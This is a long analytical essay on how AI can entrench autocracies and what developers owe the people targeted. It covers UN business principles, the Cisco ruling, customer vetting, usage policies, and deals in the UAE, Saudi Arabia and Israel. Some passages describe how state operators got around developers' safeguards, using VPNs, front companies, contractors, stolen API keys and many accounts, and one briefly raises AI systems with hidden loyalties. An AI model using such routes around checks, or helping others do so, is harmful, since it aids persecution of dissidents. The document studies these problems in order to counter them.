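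Keeping a regime in power permanently would take a far larger cut in its risk of collapse than keeping it in power longer. With a 3.7% risk of collapse each year, a regime has about a 2% chance of lasting a century. Cutting that risk by 1.3 percentage points, to 2.4%, raises the chance to about 9%. If domestic threats made up two-thirds of the original risk and AI eliminated all of them, the remaining 1.2% a year, from foreign wars for example, would still bring the regime down within a century about 70% of the time.

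The claim depends on several assumptions that must all hold for a very long time. The first is that machines replace the people who use force as well as those who carry out surveillance. In January 2026, Iran's regime still needed men with rifles, including foreign militias. Armed drones and robots could change that, but a regime would need enough of them to control whole cities, and people to supply and repair them until machines could do that too.

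Whether AI helps a ruler stay in power also depends on whether the machines are loyal to him. Forethought warns that AI could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It raises this as a way for plotters to seize power, but a sitting dictator would face the same danger. He can't look inside the system to check whom it serves, and neither can most of his advisers. If a foreign company built it, he has to trust that company and its government too.

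The ruler would also have to keep any organized opposition from surviving. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, which treats AI as a serious threat to civil society, cites the political scientist Eva Bellin's argument about the Arab Spring uprisings of the early 2010s. Tunisia had a large, independent labor union that could press its new rulers to become democratic. Egypt's rulers had repressed or bought off such groups, and its transition failed. If AI helps the police break up every union and association while it is small, there might be nobody able to replace even a regime in crisis. This is the most plausible part of the argument for very long rule, because it needs no robots and only extends what Xu and others have already measured in China. But the White Paper protests spread through several cities without an organization for the police to break up.

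Finally, if the machines obey only the ruler, no one controls them after he dies, and whoever can reset them first takes over. If they obey whoever holds his office or his password, then his relatives, guards and engineers have a reason to kill him.

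## Why AI developers might bear responsibility

When a ruler relies on a foreign company for AI, the company has to decide what it owes the people he uses it on. The case for a duty is strongest when a developer knows, or should know, that a customer is using its model to persecute people, and weakest when the developer has published a model that anyone can run. Current law does little to enforce a duty in either case.

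The simplest reason a developer might have a duty is that its product did some of the work. Claude, for example, did most of the engineering on Mali's surveillance platform. A developer may also be the only outsider who knows what is happening. The Malians profiled by the platform had no way to find out, but Anthropic could see the consultant's requests. Still, being able to help doesn't always create a duty to help, and a company can notice such uses only by monitoring its customers, which reduces the privacy of innocent ones.

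Profit is a weaker ground for responsibility in a case like Mali's, because one consultant's subscription brings in very little money. Profit would matter more if a company had a large contract to run a ministry's systems.

### Causing a harm, contributing to it, or being linked to it

The usual standard for sorting such cases is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles create no new legal obligations, but they apply to every business, including those working in countries whose governments ignore human rights. Under the principles, companies should measure their conduct against the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the main treaties that followed it. These rights include privacy, free expression and freedom from arbitrary arrest.

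Ruggie (2016), who led the writing of the principles, explained in a letter that a company's responsibility for a harm depends on how it is involved. A company that causes a harm should stop and make amends. A company that contributes to a harm caused by someone else should stop contributing, help to make amends, and use its influence to reduce whatever harm remains. If a company is only linked to a harm because a business partner caused it using the company's product, it should use what influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if it has none and can't get any.

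BSR's guide for AI companies, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), gives examples of causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it. A security firm causes harm if it builds a surveillance tool and uses it to spy on dissidents. A supplier contributes to the resulting discrimination if it knowingly sells a developer training data full of discriminatory material. A developer whose chatbot has strong safeguards is only linked to the harm if somebody tricks the chatbot into producing disinformation.

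Since the police make the arrests, an AI developer will rarely be the cause of one. The harder question is usually whether it contributed.

Suppose a police unit poses as a translation agency to sign up for a chatbot, then uses it to compile files on a banned religious group. If the developer had good safeguards and no way to tell, it is only linked to what the police do. By BSR's test, it may be contributing if it knew or should have known and did nothing. Its position can therefore change if one of its investigators identifies the account's owner and the developer fails to act.

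It is harder to say what a developer should have known when its software, rather than its staff, deals with the customer. The Chinese police academy student described earlier got Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Perhaps nobody at Anthropic saw the exchange at the time, but the company could have found out, because anyone who read it would have understood what the guidance was for.

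When an interior ministry signs a contract in its own name, the developer knows who the customer is but not necessarily how it will use the model. The use may be harmless, such as translating passport forms. But BSR treats customizing a product in ways that make misuse more likely as a sign that the developer is contributing to harm. By that standard, a developer that adapts a model to rank citizens by how likely they are to protest is contributing, even if it never learns whom the police arrest. If its own engineers ran the searches, it would come close to causing the harm.

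Open-weight models fit the three categories badly. A ministry that downloads one has no contract with the developer, though the United Nations principles define business relationships broadly enough that the developer might still count as linked. But the developer can no longer use its influence or end the relationship. Any duties it has therefore apply before release, when it can still test how well the model picks out dissidents and decide whether to publish it. It would also have to consider the citizens who could retrain the model to weaken its political censorship.

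*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, does not settle these cases because it covers governments and companies that buy and use AI, but not its developers.

### What the law requires

Because the principles aren't law, victims who want compensation have to find a statute that lets them sue. In 2011 members of Falun Gong sued the American networking company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed and built much of the Golden Shield, the police surveillance program whose effects on arrests and spending Xu studied, and that the authorities had used it to find and torture them. Sherman (2026) reports in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* that Cisco said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web.

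The plaintiffs relied on two US laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 allows suits against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. An appeals court let the case go ahead in 2023, but the Supreme Court ended it on June 23, 2026.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), six justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. They reasoned that only Congress should create such rights and that these cases interfere with foreign policy. Eight justices agreed that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 doesn't cover people who only help a torturer.

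The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cisco were true, or say that helping torturers is lawful. Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibits aiding and abetting the abuses in the case. According to the United Nations principles, the usual test in international criminal law is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime. The ruling left the victims without a US court that could apply this test to their claims.

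In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026), David Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, argues that the Court "effectively cleared the way" for American companies to help repressive governments. Scheffer had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, and his claim seems a little too strong. Sanctions, export controls and criminal law still apply, and Congress could pass a new law. Such suits also seldom succeeded before the ruling. By Scheffer's figures, 52 of the 300 filed by 2022 had succeeded. But many plaintiffs had won large settlements, as the majority noted, and a company that can't lose in court has little reason to settle.

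The EU has gone further than the United States in making human rights checks a legal duty, but its rules barely cover an AI developer's customers. A 2024 directive requires very large companies to look for human rights harms in their own operations and among their business partners. Once a product is made, the 2024 text covers only the partners that distribute, transport or store it, not what buyers do with it. The original text also required member states to make companies liable to victims in civil courts. Rühl (2026) reports in *The King is Dead, Long Live the King* that a 2026 revision removed that requirement, and urges governments to provide for liability anyway.

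The EU's 2021 regulation on exports of dual-use goods and software, which have both civilian and military uses, also covers products specially designed for covert surveillance. An exporter that knows such a product is intended for repression must tell its national authority, which decides whether to require a license. This could stop the sale of a phone-tapping system, but a general-purpose language model isn't specially designed for surveillance.

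The EU's AI Act bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but only for systems sold or used in the EU. None of these laws would require a developer to ask why an autocracy's interior ministry wants a general-purpose model, provided the ministry isn't under sanctions. Nor would they require a developer to warn people its customer has profiled.

### Whether another supplier would step in

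Many people doubt that a developer's refusal achieves anything, since the customer can go elsewhere. Some of the surveillance operators that Anthropic studied had already done so.

How much a developer achieves by refusing depends on how good the next-best option is. Suppose a ministry could profile 10,000 people a year with the best hosted model, 7,000 with the second-best, and 4,000 with an open-weight model on its own computers. If only the best model's developer refuses, the ministry profiles 3,000 fewer people. If the second-best model's developer also refuses, it profiles 6,000 fewer. If the open-weight model is as good as the others, refusing doesn't reduce the number of people profiled.

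The last case may be common for simple jobs such as translating posts, since none of the state-aligned operators in Anthropic's report needed its most powerful models. A ruler has fewer alternatives for harder engineering. The Falun Gong plaintiffs alleged that China turned to American companies because its own engineers lacked the expertise to build the Golden Shield. If so, those companies could have delayed the system by refusing, although Chinese engineers might eventually have caught up.

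Refusing can also have a drawback, because the developer can't see what a customer does after it moves to an open-weight model. We know about many of the operations described in earlier sections only because the operators used hosted models.

A developer is still responsible for work it does knowingly, even if the customer could have gone elsewhere. A getaway driver is guilty even if the robbers had a second driver waiting. Under the United Nations principles, whether an alternative exists matters only when a company depends on a business partner it can't replace. The principles contain no exception for customers who could buy elsewhere. But the availability of alternatives does affect which duties are worth their cost. For example, a developer shouldn't spend millions keeping a ministry from using a service that the ministry can run itself.

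### What a developer can foresee

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can't predict what each of them will do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a suit that accused social media companies of aiding a terrorist attack because Islamic State had used their platforms. The companies had treated the group much like any other user, and the justices thought this too remote from the attack to count as aiding it.

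The Cisco allegations were different because they concerned one customer with a stated purpose. A developer that serves a disguised police unit falls somewhere between the two cases. It doesn't know which accounts belong to the police, but after the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, it has reason to expect that some do.

A developer that can foresee the kind of misuse that might occur has enough reason to look for it. Under the United Nations principles, a company with too many business partners to check them all should concentrate on those where the risk of severe harm is greatest. For an AI developer, this probably means police forces, intelligence agencies and the companies that sell to them.

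A customer's stated purpose is also a poor guide to what the customer will do later. Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a face-recognition system, for paying fares. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests. The paper advises developers to assume that governments may repurpose public systems, and to build in technical safeguards because users ignore procedural ones. So a developer that checks its customers only at the start, however carefully, can miss the harm.

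### Judging governments and cutting off their citizens

Another objection is that private companies should not decide which governments are legitimate, because they are unelected and usually know less about foreign countries than diplomats do. The Supreme Court majority kept judges out of the Falun Gong case partly because of similar worries about foreign policy.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by judging what the customer wants to do. A rule against compiling lists of peaceful protesters applies to Norway as well as to Iran. But the developer still has to determine the facts. Russia declared Alexei Navalny's organization extremist, and Iranian officials blamed terrorists for the deaths of protesters. A request to identify extremists may come from a government that faces real bombers or from one that calls its critics extremists. The principles recommend asking independent experts,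 including human rights defenders, which would help but not settle every case.

This objection is in tension with the claim that another supplier would step in. If a ministry can easily buy the same service elsewhere, a company that refuses to provide it imposes nothing on the country. If the ministry can't, both the refusal and the worry about private power over a foreign state matter.

Refusing to serve a whole country is harder to defend, because it also cuts off the country's dissidents and students. State agencies can often get around a ban with a front company or an open-weight model, while an ordinary person may have only the free version of a foreign chatbot. Ordinary people would lose little in China, whose government already blocks ChatGPT, and more in Morocco, where the internet is mostly open.

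Under the United Nations principles, a company should consider how ending a business relationship would affect people's rights. But benefits elsewhere don't make up for a failure to respect rights, so a developer can't justify helping the secret police by pointing to the students it teaches. It can stop serving the police without withdrawing its service from the students.

### The same systems in democracies

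Democratic governments use similar tools, so a duty that covered only autocracies might look hypocritical. Sania and colleagues used mostly official documents, audits and investigative reporting to compare six AI systems and trace each from conception to current use.

| System | Where | Purpose | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading license plates | Police give vague reasons for their searches, so audits reveal little |
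| Face-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in the street | Officers have wide discretion, and rules are patchy |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests, it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, used in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Combining police data on residents | Cameras single out Uyghurs, and simple rules decide detentions |
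| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments | Police use it to find protesters |

Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type doesn't fully explain which systems have features that enable authoritarian practices, such as merged databases and safeguards that exist only on paper. They also find that these features don't depend on highly capable models.

Their evidence doesn't show that the systems do equal harm. They chose only six, and they looked for features that enable abuse, leaving the study of features that restrain it to later work. The outcomes they report suggest that the harms differ. Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck after tests showed that it was biased and worse than the existing method, while Russia exempted its security agencies from its law on biometric data. Lavender shows the limit of democratic restraint, since people in Gaza can't vote out the government that uses it on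 them.

The study gives developers a good reason to apply the same rules to every police force, but a much weaker reason to have no rules for autocracies, where courts, voters and journalists are less able to correct developers' mistakes.

### What developers might owe

These arguments support seven possible duties, which differ in how much they ask and in what justifies them.

- Know the customer. A developer would check who is buying, who owns the buyer and what it plans to do, with the closest checks for security agencies and their suppliers. Without such checks, it can hardly claim that it had no way of knowing.
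- Forbid persecution. Its usage policy would ban tracking or profiling people for their politics or religion, whichever government asks. BSR gives the failure to write such a rule as an example of what can turn a link into a contribution.
- Detect violations. It would keep looking for forbidden uses after the sale, because customers lie and purposes change. This is possible only for models it hosts, and it should limit how much of its innocent users' text its staff can read.
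- Disclose what it finds. The United Nations principles call for formal reports from companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm, in a form that doesn't endanger the victims. A developer could also publish government requests to change its model's answers.
- Notify victims. The Iranian organization that used Claude to analyze tweets picked out 39 opposition accounts to monitor, and their owners might have wanted to know. But a warning can itself put someone in danger if the police are reading that person's messages. The duty is clearest where the developer contributed to the harm and therefore owes the victims a remedy.
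- Limit supply. It would refuse service to agencies with a record of severe abuse, and hold back the weights of a model that would help them much more than existing ones do. This is the only duty on the list that can stop a state from running a dangerous open-weight model, and only if the developer acts before release.
- Keep state propaganda out of the model's answers. Nobody has to misuse a chatbot for it to repeat a government's line, since Waight and colleagues found that state media can influence a model through its training data. The developer chose that data and supplies the answers, so it comes closer to causing this harm than any other on the list. It also can't blame a customer.

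## Vetting customers

Several of these duties depend on knowing who the customer is. Developers now check some customers' location, identity and ownership, which can keep out a company that openly gives an address in Beijing. The checks do much less to stop a security service that buys under someone else's name. When a government buys in its own name, the developer often can't see what it does with the product, or has promised not to look.

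### What developers ask, and when

The first check is usually location. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists the places where customers may use its API, which lets other software send requests to its models. OpenAI may suspend accounts that use the service anywhere else or offer it to people there. Anthropic restricts its Claude website to people "physically located" in regions it supports. It also checks that the billing address on a customer's card is in a supported place.

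OpenAI's list excludes some autocracies and includes others. It omits China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which are rivals of the United States or targets of its sanctions, but includes Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Eritrea and Turkmenistan. The location check therefore accepts the police in Riyadh but rejects a bakery in Minsk. According to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), Anthropic excludes China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, citing legal, regulatory and security risks.

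Anthropic found that Chinese companies were getting around its country restrictions by opening subsidiaries elsewhere. In response, its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on September 4, 2025, barred any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the rule the first public one of its kind from a major US AI company and said it could affect hundreds of millions in revenue.

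The ownership rule is hard to apply to chains of companies. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Dubai. Multiplying the stakes gives the Shanghai company 36% of the Dubai firm, which is below the limit, but it still controls the firm through the holding company. Anthropic's wording about control should cover the firm, but someone has to trace the chain to find that out. The rule also doesn't restrict state agencies in supported countries, no matter how they treat their critics.

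Anthropic and OpenAI ask for identity documents only in some cases. According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic may ask for them when a customer wants certain capabilities or during routine checks. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets similar conditions for some products and models. OpenAI may also compare an organization's details with business or tax registers, screen it for risk, and ask how it uses or plans to use the models.

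| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Supported regions; card's billing address | Supported countries |
| Ownership | Bars majority ownership from unsupported regions | No ownership limit in its verification guide |
| Identity | Photo ID, sometimes a selfie | The same, but the ID must come from a supported country |
| Organization | Legal name, address, registration number | The same, sometimes with official documents |
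| Intended use | Not part of the identity check | May ask |
| After a failed check | Customer can retry or ask staff to look | Nobody can override the result by hand; existing access continues |

Neither guide sets a date for rechecking a verified customer. Singh (2025) reported that one ID could originally verify an organization every 90 days, but OpenAI now lets a person verify only one account or organization.

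Developers have a practical reason to leave most vetting to software. If a developer had a million business customers and a reviewer spent half an hour on each, reviewing them all would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people. That would cover only one check of each customer, at sign-up. A developer could look more closely at a few hundred police forces, intelligence agencies and their suppliers, but it would first have to know which accounts were theirs.

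### Who gets through

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the source of many cases in earlier sections, also documents users who got past the company's checks. Anthropic does not allow Claude to be used in Iran, yet two units linked to Iranian security agencies ran 16 Claude accounts between them. Another Iranian operator used free accounts spread over 16 organizations, each with a single member.

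Location is easy to fake. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a computer in another country, so a policeman in Chengdu can appear to be in Los Angeles. Getting a foreign phone number is not much harder. OpenAI has help pages about blocked internet phone numbers, but an ordinary foreign SIM card is cheap.

A VPN can also expose its user. Two of the Chinese security cases came through the same commercial VPN exit point, which helped Anthropic link them. A country rule is useful at that stage too, because a developer that finds an account run from Iran can close it without proving that its owner was persecuting anyone.

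Contractors are a bigger problem, because a developer can check its own customer carefully and still learn nothing about that customer's clients. Anthropic concluded, with medium confidence, that a contractor working for the Chinese government was behind one of the dissident-monitoring operations. A check for Chinese ownership would not flag S2T, the surveillance vendor mentioned earlier, or the Istanbul company that sold the election platform aimed at Malaysia. In each case, at least one contractor stood between Anthropic and the client who wanted the surveillance or propaganda.

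Criminals have an even simpler method, which is to steal a real customer's access. A hacker whom Anthropic associates with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a company's API key, the password its software uses to reach a model, and used it to attack other organizations for about three weeks. Any check on that account would have approved its real owner. A state's hackers could do the same.

The consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform may not have needed to hide their identity or location. OpenAI's list of supported countries includes Mali, and a passport check would only have confirmed that the customer was a consultant in Bamako. The evidence of what the consultant was building was in the requests, which a developer sees only after the customer has started work.

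Identity checks tied to the most powerful models would also have missed most of these operators, because they used less capable models. The checks should work better against networks of accounts. If each person can verify only one account, a unit that wants 16 verified accounts needs 16 people with acceptable documents.

A banned customer can also go to another developer. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity by a returning user on its platform and tipped off Anthropic, which then found an account writing batches of 50 tweets for a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya. Such tips are the closest thing the two companies have described to a shared record of banned customers.

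### OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates

When a government is the customer, the developer knows who it is selling to. In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries to spread what it called democratic AI, whose principles include "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" (OpenAI, 2025). The program's first partner was the UAE.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, nationwide access to ChatGPT, and the use of OpenAI's tools in government, healthcare and education. The company said it had worked closely with the US government on the agreement. OpenAI lists three security principles for such partnerships: extending its technological lead, building a coalition around US-built AI, and keeping the most advanced infrastructure in America. None of them sets a condition on how a partner government treats its citizens.

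OpenAI made its promises about citizens later, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). It says that it will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance in any deployment, including those for governments. For services that it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also promises that local versions will not change the substance or balance of the facts, though they may change the language or tone. If local law requires one of these services to omit something, OpenAI says that the answer will state what kind of information is missing and why.

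On the day OpenAI published those promises, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. A person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's partner is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

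The ban on persecution and mass surveillance would apply to this version. The promise about facts may not, because it is unclear whether officials using a government system count as consumers whom OpenAI serves directly. Albergotti reports that ordinary ChatGPT will remain available in the UAE, with notices when local law restricts an answer, so the public should at least be able to see when information is withheld.

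Four more agreements followed on November 2, 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the one that affects government most directly. Abu Dhabi is converting policies and regulations into a form AI can read, so OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. The pilot covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to a rule, and they make the final decision.

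This is among the most harmless uses of AI by a government. Under another, much broader agreement, Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools. The contractor problem arises again here, this time openly, because the company between OpenAI and the agencies that use its models belongs to a group that the national security adviser chairs.

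OpenAI should be able to see more of how customers use its product than a company that sells software outright. The food pilot runs on OpenAI's service, in data centers inside the UAE, and Gunitsky notes that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the big Abu Dhabi data center under American law. So OpenAI could probably detect a breach and cut off the service, but it has named no outside body to check whether it does so.

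It also has money at stake. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. When the November agreements were signed, funds from the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). If they invest, cutting off Abu Dhabi would also offend some of OpenAI's shareholders.

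Anthropic has high confidence that UAE officials were behind a covert operation run on Claude. One person ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organization for a front group. They also used Claude to compile files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on UN experts who had criticized the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The work went through an ordinary Claude account, which no government contract would have covered. Even a strict agreement between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi can't stop officials there from doing the same with another company's model.

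### Mistral in Saudi Arabia

Mistral, a French developer that publishes many of its models as open weights, has taken a different route with HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-linked AI company. The two companies plan to expand computing infrastructure, build models for Saudi Arabia and its region, and supply AI to regulated industries. Their stated aim is "sovereign AI", which lets Saudi organizations keep control of their data, models and computers.

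The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a US campaign group, objects that the partnership could strengthen Saudi surveillance and censorship, but it gives no example of abuse. It also doesn't describe any human rights review by Mistral or any promise about how the Saudi state may use the models.

The more sovereign the Saudi system is, the less Mistral can check. If Saudi organizations control the computers and the data, Mistral can't monitor requests and may have no service to cut off. Its chance to set conditions comes before it hands over the models, and perhaps again when HUMAIN wants an update or help from Mistral's engineers.

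Refusing to work with HUMAIN would have had a limited effect, because HUMAIN could have downloaded one of Mistral's open models. But it would have had to adapt the model to Saudi Arabia without Mistral's help. Under BSR's test, giving that help could also bring Mistral closer to contributing to any abuse.

HRF reports that Presight AI, a UAE company that has marketed face recognition and AI-assisted policing, is building smart-city systems for Kazakhstan, which already uses AI surveillance. This is another reason to ask what a Gulf partner will do with the technology, because a developer that vets only the first buyer would not anticipate such a sale.

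### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a company withdrawing service from a government customer involved cloud storage as much as AI, and it took place in a country that holds competitive elections. It is still relevant to autocracies because it shows what a large company can learn about a security agency it already knows.

Israel's Ministry of Defense rents storage and AI services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The contract bans harmful uses. In May 2025, after protests by staff and activists, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the contract. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

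On August 6 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the inquiry had found evidence for parts of the story, including the defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had switched off the services concerned.

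Covington never opened the customer's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. It worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, documents and messages. These records can reveal the size of an operation. If a minute of recorded speech takes about 100 kilobytes, a million three-minute calls a day would take up about 110 terabytes in a year. That storage would appear on a bill, but the same amount of satellite photographs would look much the same there. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not get.

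The withdrawal probably didn't end the surveillance. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which reproduces parts of the Guardian's report, says the unit seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

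Outsiders have asked Microsoft for more. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) published a letter to the company from Human Rights Watch and other rights groups. In December shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well Microsoft's human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to publish the findings, suspend business relationships tied to serious abuses, and add safeguards.

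Microsoft answered with a summary. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* sets out five changes:

- closer review before it signs national security contracts
- a review of how it oversees employees who hold security clearances in some foreign countries
- periodic reviews of its policies as a customer's project or the political situation changes
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
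- a channel through which employees can raise concerns anonymously

The periodic reviews come closest to the repeated checks the identity guides lack. The employee channel may prove just as useful, because the decisive information in this case came from people, not from a form the customer had filled in.

Outsiders still have to take most of this on trust. Covington worked for Microsoft, and the public has the company's summary of Covington's findings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* points out that nobody examined the military data itself and that the summary does not mention staff departures at Microsoft Israel.

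### What the checks cost users

Under OpenAI's country rule, a journalist in Belarus who wants ChatGPT to summarize a leaked budget has to break the company's terms by using a VPN and can lose the account at any time.

Identity rules can also exclude people who have moved abroad. *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, asked whether a Russian passport disqualified its holder everywhere or only in Russia. OpenAI's guide requires a document from a supported country, but this can be a residence permit. A Russian exile with a German permit can therefore probably pass, while one who has just arrived in Berlin with only a passport probably can't. OpenAI doesn't give a detailed explanation to anyone it turns down.

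For people in autocracies where the developers do offer their services, the danger is the record that an identity check creates. The check ties a legal name to an account, which may hold questions about a banned party or a minister's bank accounts. When Anthropic introduced its checks, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* found users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says that an outside company, Persona, holds the ID images, and that Anthropic does not train models on them and shares them only with its fraud prevention partners or when valid legal process requires it. These terms protect users from advertisers but are less reassuring to someone whose own government writes the laws, although a court in Cairo may find it hard to enforce an order against a company in San Francisco.

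The checks apply only in certain cases, so a cautious dissident can often avoid them by using only ordinary features. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks individual users for a government ID and makes no exceptions.

Users whom vetting excludes can also turn to open-weight models. HRF recommends small ones that run on a phone without an internet connection, such as one in the Ornith-1.5 family, because nobody else can read the conversation or require a passport. Ornith is built on Qwen, a Chinese model, and HRF warns that models with Chinese origins may repeat the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda.

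## Usage policies and their enforcement

Once a customer has passed vetting, a developer relies mainly on its usage policy, the rules for what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy forbids most of what the state-linked operators in its September 2026 report did with Claude, but they did it until Anthropic found them and closed their accounts.

Usage policies work best against a customer who openly asks for something forbidden and needs the model every day to get it, and worst against one who needs a piece of software written only once. A powerful government can also demand different rules, as the US Department of Defense did in early 2026.

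### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who uses Claude, including people who reach it through a cloud company or a reseller. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect eight days later.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
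| Tracking people | Bans tracking anyone's movements, communications or associations without consent, even from data already collected | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without their authorization |
| Surveillance software | Bans building or improving tools for the surveillance it prohibits | No separate rule |
| Files on individuals | Bans dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | Bans classifying people by behavior or personal traits, and inferring sensitive attributes |
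| Police work | Bans making or suggesting decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or sentence | Requires OpenAI's approval, and human review of high-stakes decisions |
| Censorship for governments | Bans picking out content for a government to censor | No rule that names it |
| Influence operations | Bans fake accounts and outlets, hidden sponsors, and planting misleading sources for AI systems to draw on | Bans deceit, impersonation and election interference |
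| Political campaigning | Allows it unless it is deceptive or disruptive | Bans it, along with lobbying |
| Government customers | May tailor the rules by contract | May grant exceptions case by case |

OpenAI requires approval for any national security, law enforcement or intelligence use. A disguised police unit won't ask for approval, but the rule lets OpenAI close the unit's account without proving that it persecuted anyone. OpenAI also now requires approval for services that give other people direct access to its models. That helps a little with the contractor problem, though an application that only uses a model in its own features doesn't need approval. The election platform that the Istanbul company sold in Malaysia would probably count as such an application.

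Anthropic's ban on building surveillance tools is the rule that best fits Mali's platform, because Claude wrote the software and never saw the dossiers. If only profiling were banned, a programmer could argue that he had profiled nobody.

Anthropic's rule on censorship would bar a ministry from using Claude to find posts to delete. It is less clear how the rule applies to the Chinese system, where private platforms delete posts because the law requires it. Anthropic allows content moderation, the ordinary removal of posts that break a site's rules, as long as it doesn't serve a forbidden purpose. A forum owner who removes complaints about the police to keep his license is both moderating his own site and censoring for the government.

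Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on political use have diverged. An older version of Anthropic's policy banned lobbying and promoting any candidate, party or political position. In September 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and to voter and campaign targeting, so that people could use Claude for legitimate political discussion and research. The current text no longer has a rule naming voter targeting. OpenAI still forbids customers from using its models to decide which voter should receive which message, and bans segmented campaign messages even if a person checks them before they go out.

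Neither policy clearly prohibits the propaganda that suits an informational autocrat best. Suppose a state broadcaster uses a model to write cheerful reports about new roads but never asks it for one about closed hospitals. The reports are accurate, carry the broadcaster's name, and aren't part of an election campaign. It would be hard to write a rule against this without also restricting the press offices of elected governments.

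Developers can enforce rules like these only on the models they host.

### Exceptions for governments

Anthropic may agree to looser terms with a government customer if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't limit this exception to democracies. Gizmodo describes complaints that the strict wording of Anthropic's earlier surveillance rules stifled the work of the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

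OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published on July 8, 2026, introduced principles under which the company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without human judgment, or uses that evade legal oversight. The principles also rule out inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people to disadvantage them, and retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

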